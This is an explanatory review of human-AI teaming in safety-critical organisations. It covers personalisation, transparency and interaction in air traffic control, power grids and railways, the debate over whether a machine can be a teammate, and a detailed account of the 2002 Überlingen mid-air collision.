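# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical organisations: personalisation, transparency and human-machine interaction

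## What human-AI teaming means and why its design is said to matter more

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system pursue a shared goal, each relying on what the other does. Some researchers use an older name, human-autonomy teaming, and researchers still dispute what a machine must be able to do before "team" is the right word. Safety-critical organisations are those whose operating errors can cause death, serious injury or major damage, such as air traffic control centres, hospitals, railways and the control rooms of power grids. They have used automation for decades, but several groups of researchers now argue that AI makes three parts of the design more important: how well the system fits its individual user, how much that user can see of what it is doing and why, and how the two interact.

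An AI system calculates that two aircraft converging at the same height in an air traffic controller's sector of airspace will pass too close. It proposes that one of them turn fifteen degrees to the right, and the radar display shows the turn as a line from that aircraft. The controller has seconds to respond. They can accept the turn with one click, adjust it by five degrees, send the aircraft left instead, order a climb or descent, or reject the proposal and move the other aircraft. The controller remains responsible for whichever option they choose.

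In a simulator study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues put professional controllers in Italy and Sweden in roughly this position. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The nearest candidate, the ARGOS prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, is still in development and uses hand-made rules of thumb instead of recent AI techniques.

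The task in the scene is conflict detection and resolution, which means finding aircraft that are set to pass too close to each other and changing a course, height or speed to prevent it. The proposed turn is an advisory, an action that a system recommends and a person may accept, alter or reject. A key measure is the closest point of approach, the smallest distance the two aircraft will reach on their present paths, which controllers give in nautical miles.

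Suppose the system aims for seven nautical miles and this controller habitually leaves ten. The turn is safe, and it still looks wrong to the person who must approve it. Personalisation means fitting a system's advice, explanations or controls to the individual who uses it, and strategic conformance is the degree to which the machine's way of solving a problem appears to match that individual's own. ("Appears", because the machine may reach the same turn by quite different calculations.)

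Transparency is the degree to which a system lets its user see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A bare line on the screen shows little of this. Drawing a solution space diagram around the aircraft adds transparency by marking which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The designer could also add an explanation of the reasons for a particular output, such as a sentence giving the distance the turn is meant to achieve.

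Human-machine interaction covers the displays, controls and procedures through which person and machine inform, direct and correct each other, including what happens when the person does nothing. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes a prototype that sequences take-offs and landings on a single runway. If the tower controller does not respond within a short time, the prototype implements its own change to the sequence, so a distracted controller accepts the change by default.

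### Machines that act and people who watch

Automation is a machine carrying out a task in ways its designers fixed in advance, as an autopilot does when it holds a set height. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions in situations that nobody fully specified beforehand. A railway system that detects a delay, chooses which trains to re-route and makes the change itself has considerable autonomy. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation, which follows predefined rules or scripts, from AI systems, which can learn from data and adapt. Learning and autonomy need not go together. The simulated adviser in the opening scene used machine learning, but it could not turn an aircraft out of a conflict until the controller clicked.

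Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An air traffic controller has all three levels when they see two aircraft at the same height, understand that their tracks cross and foresee when the aircraft will be too close. People tend to lose situation awareness when they watch a machine do the work. According to Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues, these operators are slow to notice that they must step in, and then need more time to work out what state the system is in.

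Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, as when an air traffic controller accepts a sound turn the system recommends but rejects one that would send the aircraft towards another. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a power-grid example in which an operator trusts the AI system's recommendations too much in an emergency and neglects the manual action an overloaded line needs, and the failure spreads into a wide outage. Operators who trust a useful system too little leave it unused. According to Kirwan, automation bias affects both new and experienced users, and training does not easily cure it.

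When an organisation introduces an AI system, its staff already judge how far to trust one another. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes controllers who continuously assess the trustworthiness of colleagues, institutions and tools. It advises organisations to adapt these existing trust practices when they introduce AI, rather than replace them.

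### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of these difficulties are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, explained how automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are the hard ones, and they become harder because skill fades without use. A formerly experienced operator who has been watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

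Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over has not had that time to prepare.

Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A worse problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the computer works too fast and considers too many factors for anyone to verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

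Bainbridge proposed that when a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. The paper also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

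Endsley (2023) found in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that these warnings still held forty years later. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. Transparency and interaction therefore mattered a great deal even before cockpits had learned systems.

### Why AI might make the three matters more important

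The core of the argument that design matters more with AI appears in *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control*, where Westin, Hilburn and colleagues write that as automation grows more sophisticated and complex, people's understanding of it tends to suffer. They add that researchers have responded with either more transparency or more personalisation. The full argument has four premises, which come from different researchers, who have little evidence to draw on. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reviewers of research on human-AI interaction in safety-critical industries report that only 13 of the 481 articles they found met their criteria.

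The argument starts from the claim that learned systems are harder to predict than fixed rules. Kirwan writes that in ordinary programming, the machine does exactly what the programmer specified as long as its inputs are stable, and a software analyst can explain all of it. Endsley argues that machine learning leaves no distinct logic to inspect. Even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system is using. Users have to develop their own understanding of the system through experience, and they often get it wrong. If the system keeps learning, their understanding can also become outdated without their noticing. Kirwan concludes that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow the system's reasoning unless its designers add a layer of explanation.

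MAHALO's *High-level questions*, a page from the European project behind the simulator study, says that any automation, rule-based or learned, tends to be designed as a "black box". The premise therefore needs to be tested by comparing learned and rule-based systems that do the same job. It would fail if operators could predict the learned system as well as the rule-based one. It would matter less if operators did not need such understanding, and Mussi and colleagues allow that people running a network minute by minute may not have to understand the algorithms, provided that the system's actions are safe.

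The next premise is that machines are moving from carrying out actions to proposing decisions on which experts legitimately differ. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* anticipates a shift from automation as a software tool to an autonomous agent that cooperates with the controller. In the simulator study, Westin and colleagues accept that one design for everybody suits standard procedures and tasks with a clear best answer. They think it is poorly suited to urgent conflicts between aircraft, because the best solution is partly subjective and nobody wants the controller and the machine "arguing" over it.

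Power grids and railways present similar choices, which Mussi and colleagues examined through cases developed with companies that run these networks. A grid engineer with an overloaded line can change how the grid is connected, shift generation between plants, limit consumption or use batteries. At present the engineer explores these options manually, using simulations and experience, and weighs the likelihood of trouble against the harm it would do. During a disruption, a railway dispatcher can change a train's speed, path or platform, but keeping one train punctual may delay another, and the effects of a local decision can spread through the whole network. Two competent dispatchers could defend different plans. If so, users may resist even good advice when it ignores how they work, which is the argument for personalisation.

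Evidence that experts converge when they face the same problem would count against this, as would evidence that they differ but readily accept any safe answer. Some of the differences may also be noise, and a preference that does not last is a poor basis for designing a system. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviewed 16 studies, reports that controllers mostly turned aircraft in some studies and preferred to change height in others. The same controller's choices also vary over time, though more experienced controllers seem steadier.

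Another argument is that the person remains answerable for the outcome and so needs the means to judge and intervene. Kirwan cites principles that the aviation researcher Billings drew up in the 1990s, after a series of accidents that followed the arrival of computerised cockpits. The first is that "the human must be in command", which requires being involved, and being involved requires being informed. Kirwan adds that controllers face a legal double bind. After an accident, those who followed AI advice may have to tell a court why they did not recognise that it was faulty, and those who ignored it will have to explain why.

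The means to intervene also have to work in time. Mussi and colleagues define the Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded power line will heat up and disconnect itself in twenty minutes, and the remedy takes twelve minutes to work. The operator has eight minutes to decide, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to work through would come too late.

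Bainbridge's impossible task is already a reason to doubt this premise. If nobody can check the machine's decisions in time, a better display will not make a person able to answer for them. Testing the premise would mean checking whether operators with fuller displays and finer controls catch more of a system's errors than operators without them. Mussi and colleagues themselves call the evidence on how transparency affects human performance limited. According to CORDIS, the EU's research project database, the European project behind their paper has since drawn up test protocols that cover trust and workload as well as the AI system's reliability. Their railway case also suggests another way to protect people. The signalling works independently of the system that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision cannot create a dangerous situation. Where engineers can build a barrier like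 that, safety depends less on the dispatcher's judgement.

The last premise is that learned systems, unlike fixed ones, can adapt to individuals. Westin and colleagues make this claim for air traffic control, where a model could learn from a controller's past solutions and give advice in the same style. Mussi and colleagues look further ahead to assistants that would estimate an operator's stress and mental workload from bodily signals and adjust the flow of information. Kirwan describes a cockpit prototype that already does something like this. It uses breathing, heart rate and skin conductance to detect when a sudden event has startled the pilot, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. Kirwan also expects pilots to worry about such recordings, because the data could affect assessments of their medical fitness to fly.

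This premise would fail if people were too inconsistent, or supplied too little data, for a model to learn their habits. It would also weaken if a fixed system with a few adjustable settings worked just as well. Westin and colleagues suggest trying a similar adviser that still aims for the best solution but lets controllers adjust some of its parameters, with separation distance as the leading candidate. Adaptation should make a machine more predictable to its user if it solves problems as they do, but a machine that keeps adjusting is the changing system that Endsley warns about. The balance may well differ between a machine that learns a controller's habits once and one that keeps learning through every shift.

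## The dispute over whether a machine can be a teammate

A machine that learns a controller's habits and adjusts to them begins to resemble a colleague, and many researchers now call such a machine a teammate. Others think the word is harmful. The dispute is partly about definitions, but it also matters in practice, because the name an organisation gives a system may influence whom people blame when it fails and what its designers try to build.

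Two experiments on "human-AI teams" can have very little in common. In one, a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building; in another, two people and an AI system take aerial reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, compared 54 experiments by who depends on whom, whether members could swap roles, who leads and how information travels. They found five main types of team, plus eight experiments that each had a unique structure, and they doubt that findings from one type carry over to another. Findings are even harder to apply to control rooms and hospitals, because the most common arrangement was one person and one AI system trying to win a game.

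Usage is also inconsistent in safety-critical industries. For their review, *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) found 640 articles and kept 24, rejecting many of the others because they involved no users. (The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary gives 13 articles out of 481, probably because it describes an earlier version of the review.) The review's tally of terms for what the person and the system did together does not include "teaming". Thirteen of the 24 articles used "interaction" or "collaboration", four used another word, such as "handover" or "partnership", and seven had no term for it.

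Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reviewed 45 of the most connected papers from a set of 364 recent ones and found no consistent definition. In the definition they wrote themselves, people and at least partly autonomous AI systems act as team members with complementary abilities, depend on each other, pursue a common goal and change roles as the work proceeds. They also need trust, shared situation awareness and shared mental models, meaning compatible understandings of the task and of each other. Hughes and Habli quote this definition and ask how anyone would use it to tell a teammate from a tool. The only "team" they can find in it is someone's perception that the AI system is a teammate.

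### Where automation ends and autonomy begins

If only autonomous machines can be teammates, someone has to decide which machines count as autonomous. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that all machines run algorithms, and they place the distinction "in the eye of the human beholder". A pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but has to believe that the drone will help when needed.

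On this view, the dividing line matters because it changes how people think about the machine. People can simply operate a machine they can predict precisely, but otherwise they start to reason about its goals and abilities, as they would with a person. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants complied twice as often with a drone's route planner once they could see the reason for a proposed route change. Their trust in the planner then no longer predicted whether they complied. Transparency had a large effect here, but more compliance is an improvement only if the planner is right.

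Under the beholder test, whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on how well its user has been trained. The flight management systems in airliners follow rules that engineers fixed in advance, but Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) note in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that these systems often leave pilots wondering what they are doing, why, and what they will do next. A confused pilot finds such a system as hard to predict as an autonomous one, and a good training course could make it count as automation again. This is acceptable to a psychologist who wants to know how pilots will behave, but probably not to a regulator deciding which systems need extra approval.

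The alternative is to look at how much authority the machine has. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), a separate review usually cited under the name of its co-author Thomas O'Neill, uses a ten-level scale that runs from fully manual control to a computer that ignores the human. It counts a machine as a teammate from level 5 upwards. In the target-spotting experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, the level 4 software suggested what an object might be and the participant identified it. At level 5, the software marked the object itself, and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless somebody vetoes its plan in time. The runway prototype, which changes the take-off sequence if the tower controller stays silent, belongs roughly at this level.

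This line does not depend on the user's understanding. Berretta and colleagues object that the scale is too crude for complex work between people and machines and leaves out differences in perspective. The objection has some merit, because the same machine can fall on both sides of the line. Lyons and colleagues describe an Air Force system in which software agents help one operator to command several unmanned vehicles. They count it as automation when the agents react automatically to an event that the operator and designers agreed on beforehand, and as autonomy when the agents rearrange the vehicles to meet a demand that nobody foresaw.

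### What makes a team

Lyons and colleagues take their definition of a team from the organisational psychologists Kozlowski and Bell. A team consists of two or more individuals who do work that matters to an organisation, share at least one goal and interact socially. They depend on each other for their tasks, keep track of who belongs and who does what, and work inside a larger organisation that sets their objectives and limits. A shift of air traffic controllers easily meets all of these criteria.

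The two requirements a machine may not meet are a shared goal and social interaction. An advisory system has the goal its designers gave it and cannot weigh that goal against others as a controller would. Lyons and colleagues reply that requiring this is too demanding. They argue that a military unit also takes its strategic aims from above, and that a machine could pursue more immediate goals within the same hierarchy. People also apply social rules to machines, whether or not the designers intended it. When researchers asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent, about a third called theirs a teammate.

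From human teams, Lyons and colleagues derive five requirements for a human-autonomy team. The machine needs a high degree of agency, meaning the ability and authority to act on its own decisions. It must communicate, and what it communicates must let people understand what it intends to do. The person and the machine must share mental models, and each must depend on the other. (Berretta and colleagues credit this list to the O'Neill review, apparently by mistake, which gives some idea of how tangled the literature has become.)

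The O'Neill review sets stricter requirements for the machine and says less about social life. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, its co-author McNeese summarises the definition of a team as members who depend on each other and pursue a common goal, including at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and significant agency. The full review adds that there is no team unless people recognise the machine as a member.

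Schelble and colleagues included only 76 articles, all describing simulations, and 57 of these used military or emergency tasks. They excluded interviews with anaesthetists and anaesthetic nurses because the interviews concerned decision support. They also excluded a paper on a breast-cancer detector because they could not tell whether it involved a team. Anyone who cites this research in a hospital is therefore extrapolating a long way, and Lyons and colleagues give a similar warning about their own mostly military examples.

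The recognition requirement seems the weakest part of the definition. It would let a hospital create or dissolve a team by changing what it tells its staff, without changing the software. The best defence is that beliefs about membership change behaviour. In a 1996 experiment that Schelble and colleagues describe, people whose task made them depend on a computer felt more cooperative, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. But in a control room, conforming more to a machine when it is wrong is automation bias. The experiment supports the claim that membership matters, but it does not show that an organisation should encourage it.

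### Whether "teammate" is a useful model

The case for the team model began with a complaint that when a person and a machine fail together, the failure is usually blamed on human error. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that many of these combinations work only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate and cooperate badly, and they wanted designers to fix the machines.

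Klein and colleagues worked out what a machine teammate would need by looking at how people coordinate. People who act together agree, often without saying so, to pursue the joint goal and to warn the others before dropping out, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. The partners must also be able to predict and redirect each other and maintain their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The machine's status and intentions have to be visible too, which later writers call observability.

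In the opening scene with the two converging aircraft, observability would let the controller see which conflict the system is working on before a turn appears on the display. Predictability would let the controller guess roughly what the turn will be. Directability would let the controller send the aircraft left instead, or tell the system to keep aircraft ten nautical miles apart from now on. The report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) from the US National Academies adopts Johnson and Bradshaw's definition of directability, under which the machine may also redirect the person.

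Berretta and colleagues list four conditions that the National Academies set for a successful human-AI team. People must be able to anticipate the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its output and control it. These conditions concern what people can do and don't require the machine to have feelings, loyalty or responsibility, so someone could accept all four and still dislike the word "teammate".

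The team model is most useful when it exposes a fault that an engineer might otherwise miss. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice on a wing. An automatic system can compensate for the uneven lift without showing the crew that anything is wrong until it nears the limit of what it can do, so the crew takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is a fixed alarm threshold, but the alarm tends to go off too early or too late. A good co-pilot would have mentioned the problem while there was still time to act, and a designer who compares the machine to a co-pilot is more likely to notice that it gives no such warning.

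Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact as people do, but they imagined future agents as team members in the way a young child or a novice can be. Like Endsley, they worried that a machine that keeps adapting becomes harder to predict, and they added that its operator may then be reluctant to adapt in return.

Experiments since then have found some of the expected gaps. Lyons and colleagues describe simulated drone crews in which software took one of three roles. These crews did as well as crews of human novices but worse than crews with an expert, and their members volunteered less information to one another. In a related study, such crews reacted more slowly to changes. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reviews similar evidence and attributes the weaker coordination to agents that fail to anticipate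 what others need, especially when something unexpected happens. However, the agent in the drone crews was a hand-built model of human thinking, and current language models communicate much more flexibly, so these results may no longer show the limits of what machines can do.

#### Three objections to the word

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known opponent of the team model. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human creativity and responsibility. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes the alternative as a "supertool", a powerful device that produces predictable results and leaves a person clearly in control. The review calls the disagreement one of the oldest in the field, dating to the 1960s, when some saw the computer as a colleague and others saw it as an extension of human ability.

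In *Hitting the Books*, Shneiderman lists responsibility first among the differences between people and computers. No legal system holds a computer liable. The US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make clear who is responsible for them. Supporters of the team model can reply that team members do not need to be equals. For example, a surgeon leads an operating team and has duties that a trainee does not. Researchers who call a machine a teammate also seldom put it in charge. In Hughes and Habli's sample, people managed others in 20 experiments, while AI systems did so in two and gave advice in 32.

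That deals with the law better than with people's intuitions. Lyons and colleagues themselves call shared accountability an unsolved problem. They cite research in which people blamed a robot less than a human operator for an error, but blamed it more as its autonomy increased. If the same holds in a control room, a controller might feel less responsible for an AI system's turn while remaining just as liable for it. These studies do not establish whether the word "teammate" adds to this effect or whether autonomy alone produces it.

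Shneiderman also objects that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people when computers can do better. One team had its rescue robot describe in written messages what its camera was "seeing", when the operators could have learned more, and faster, from the video. The example is a good one, but it counts only against that design. Berretta and colleagues include complementary abilities in their definition, and Klein and colleagues do not require speech. An adviser that shows a solution space diagram is more observable than one that writes a polite sentence, and no human colleague could draw the diagram in the time available. Shneiderman may still be right about what designers tend to do, but showing that would require comparing what they build under each metaphor, and the book extract has too few examples for that.

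A third worry is that machines will not meet people's expectations of a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from human teams. Shneiderman quotes their conclusion that when expectations go unmet, "a negative response is unavoidable". Their objection carries more weight because Nass's earlier research had shown how readily people treat computers socially. Klein and colleagues' comparison with a novice suggests a reply, since people work with novices all the time and expect less of them. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people tend to see AI systems as subordinates in any case.

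Recent evidence suggests that expectations shift with experience. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams that worked for five weeks with an AI agent, either a "Supportive Agent" or a "Cognitive Agent". Teams with the Supportive Agent rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end, so a one-session experiment would have found the opposite of the final result. Students with the Supportive Agent also used more teammate and peer vocabulary in their reflections, but rated the agent as less helpful. Word counts are a rough guide to what people think, and the estimated difference in vocabulary was very imprecise. Even so, an organisation should hesitate to treat friendly talk about a system as a sign that it is useful.

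#### The hybrid proposal

Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore make the opposite criticism of teaming, that it keeps people and machines too far apart. *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* describes teaming as an arrangement in which the AI system and the controller have separate and often fixed roles. In the "human-AI hybrid" they proposed in 2024, the two form a single unit whose division of work changes with the situation, and each keeps learning from the other. One controller might want only suggestions and another might let the system carry out certain solutions by itself under agreed conditions, but humans keep the final authority.

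The contrast with teaming is weaker than it looks, because Berretta and colleagues had already included changing roles in their definition a year earlier. Fluid roles also revive Klein and colleagues' concern about predictability. If the division of work can change during a conflict, the controller has to keep track of both the aircraft and who is handling them. It is also unclear how final authority works when a system acts under conditions that the controller approved hours before. Pham and colleagues recognise much of this and call for research on handing tasks back and on fail-safes, but they present a concept for discussion and do not compare a hybrid with a team experimentally.

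### An autopilot, an adviser and an assistant

Whether a real system counts as a teammate can depend on the definition. Three systems illustrate this: an autopilot that holds the height and heading a pilot has set, the conflict-resolution adviser from the opening scene, and a conversational assistant (a language model that a controller can ask about procedures).

| Test | Autopilot | Conflict-resolution adviser | Conversational assistant |
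|---|---|---|---|
| Can its user predict it? | Usually, so it counts as automation | Partly, so users may disagree | Often not, so it may seem autonomous |
| Is it part of a team in Kozlowski and Bell's sense? | No, it has no social interaction | Doubtful, it has a role but hardly interacts socially | Doubtful, it converses but has no settled role |
| Does it pass the O'Neill review's criteria? | No, pilots do not regard it as a member | Yes, if one click carries out the turn and controllers recognise its role | No, while it only answers questions |
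| Does it meet the "team player" requirements? | Easy to direct, but can hide trouble | Easy to direct, but may not show when it is out of its depth | Easy to direct, but hard to predict |

A weakness of the ten-level scale is that the autopilot's rating depends on how finely one divides the task. The autopilot makes constant small corrections without asking anybody, which would place it high on the scale, but the pilot chose the height and heading, which would place it at the bottom. The scale therefore cannot reliably exclude the autopilot from the team, so its exclusion has to rest on recognition.

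The adviser is at level 5, and can be a teammate, if the controller's click carries out the turn. If the controller has to enter the turn by hand, the adviser is at level 4 and counts as a tool, even though its algorithm and advice are the same. The conversational assistant fails the same test because it waits for questions, although most people would find it the most like a colleague.

Calling the autopilot a tool matches how pilots are trained and what they are responsible for. They learn the system's modes and limits, and they are responsible for its settings and for monitoring the result. The team model still improves the design because it draws attention to problems that the autopilot masks, such as ice on the wing, but designers can make those problems visible without calling the autopilot a teammate.

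The choice between tool and teammate matters more for the adviser. If it is a tool, the controller decides every turn and trains to check its advice and to keep the skill of working without it. Its designers aim for consistent advice and settings the controller can adjust. If it is a teammate, it has a role, and the organisation has to define the limits of that role. Suppose controllers come to rely on it to find conflicts and it misses one. The software cannot be held responsible, so the organisation must decide beforehand who will be: the controller, the managers who assigned the role or the manufacturer. Training would include practice in disagreeing with the adviser under time pressure, and the adviser would need a way to show when a traffic situation is beyond its capability.

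*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes how the same change might look in an industrial plant. A system that issues maintenance warnings would join the staff meeting, justify its warning and discuss what to do. Staff would oversee the system by discussing its warnings critically with it. Operators and technicians who are used to mastering their equipment would need preparation for this, and managers would have to decide what the system may do itself, such as arranging the repair date. A plant may have time for such a meeting, but an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft has only seconds, so most of the discussion would have to happen before or after the shift.

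The conversational assistant needs the opposite precaution, because people may give it a standing it does not have when they respond to its manner. The controller who acts on its answer remains responsible and should learn to check fluent answers against the written procedure, which the designers can display beside them. This arrangement is suitable only while the assistant does nothing but answer. If the organisation later lets it amend flight plans and report the changes afterwards, it moves to level 7 on the scale, although it will sound the same to the controller.

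## The Überlingen and Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Machines much simpler than a conversational assistant have already contributed to fatal accidents in which the people who depended on them could not see what they were doing. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave one crew opposite instructions. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Personalisation played no part, because both machines applied the same rules whoever was flying. The accidents are evidence about transparency and interaction, although training and organisation also contributed a great deal.

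### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of controllers on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio devices that transmit height) and recalculates every second how soon the aircraft will be at their closest. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes TCAS in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) as the last line of defence when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed.

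That night a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit, including an instructor in command and a copilot with no official duties on that flight. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

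| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic, which the crew has been watching for over a minute | TCAS warns of traffic while the copilot is away from his seat | Has not yet warned either crew |
| 43 | The instructor orders a descent before the controller finishes speaking | Flies level | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
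| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain obeys within about two seconds | Finishes the instruction, unaware of either advisory |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb advisory, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Begins to descend | Waits for a reply |
| 29 | Acknowledges and keeps descending | Descends | Repeats the instruction |
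| 22 | Descends | TCAS issues "increase descent" | Is still dealing with the Tupolev |
| 19 | The instructor searches the sky to the right | Descends faster | Reports traffic on the right at 36,000 feet, but it is on the left and already lower |
| 13 | Does not react to the Boeing's report | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Is dealing with another aircraft and does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb", and the copilot again points this out | Descends | Is still dealing with the other aircraft |
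| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | Has not seen the danger |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Either TCAS or the controller's instruction alone would have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend.

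The controller could not see what TCAS had advised because nobody had activated the automatic link that could send advisories to the ground. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing only 100 feet lower, within normal tolerance, and the next came with eight seconds left. He therefore depended on the Boeing's crew to report their descent. They did so as soon as the frequency was free, but a call from an Airbus on another frequency overlapped with theirs.

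If the controller had seen the climb advisory immediately, he might not have repeated his instruction. He repeated it seven seconds after the advisory, which ended the Tupolev crew's discussion and confirmed the instructor's decision. Later information would probably not have helped, because the BFU doubted that he could still have worked out a safe instruction once the Boeing's descent was visible.

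Under the rules, when an aircraft left its assigned height to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected. The Boeing did this about half a minute before the collision, but the controller did not know, and he went on directing the Tupolev as if he were still responsible for separating the two aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had first noticed the Boeing on their display at 27 nautical miles and had since seen its lights, whereas the Boeing's crew apparently did not notice the Tupolev until the first warning. But the Tupolev's crew did not realise that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend, although investigators later recovered that advisory from the memory of the Tupolev's own TCAS computer. The cockpit display showed the other aircraft's position, relative height and vertical trend, and the instructor may not have known that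 TCAS normally gives the two crews complementary advice.

The crew also had no clear rule about which instruction took priority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The word "advisory" was unhelpful too, because people may usually reject advice. The BFU argued that TCAS makes sense only if every crew obeys it without delay.

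Training did not make up for this. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS and practised using it on a parked aircraft, but not in a simulator, and they had never experienced a real advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted TCAS. The controller on duty had received no training in human error or teamwork, and his centre did not regularly practise working with degraded radar.

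#### The control room in Zurich

The organisation's earlier failures explain why TCAS had to act. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was running two workstations, with radar screens set to different scales, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport. He ordered the descent a minute too late to keep the required distance between the Tupolev and the Boeing.

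Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the computer systems that night. The radar was running in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know that the alert was unavailable, and a screen without an alert looked the same whether the aircraft were safe or the alert was switched off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it, and the system did not repeat it or require anyone to acknowledge it.

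The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre saw a conflict alarm about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. A technical expert and a system manager were in the Zurich control room and might have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

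The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes, and the night staffing and poor integration of TCAS into aviation as systemic causes. Hidden machine behaviour was therefore only one contributor. The controller could not see the Tupolev's advisory, which made his late but adequate instruction dangerous.

#### What changed afterwards

ICAO now gives TCAS priority over the controller, according to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management. A revised initial course for controllers, planned from November 2003, covers stress, human error and how to ask colleagues for help.

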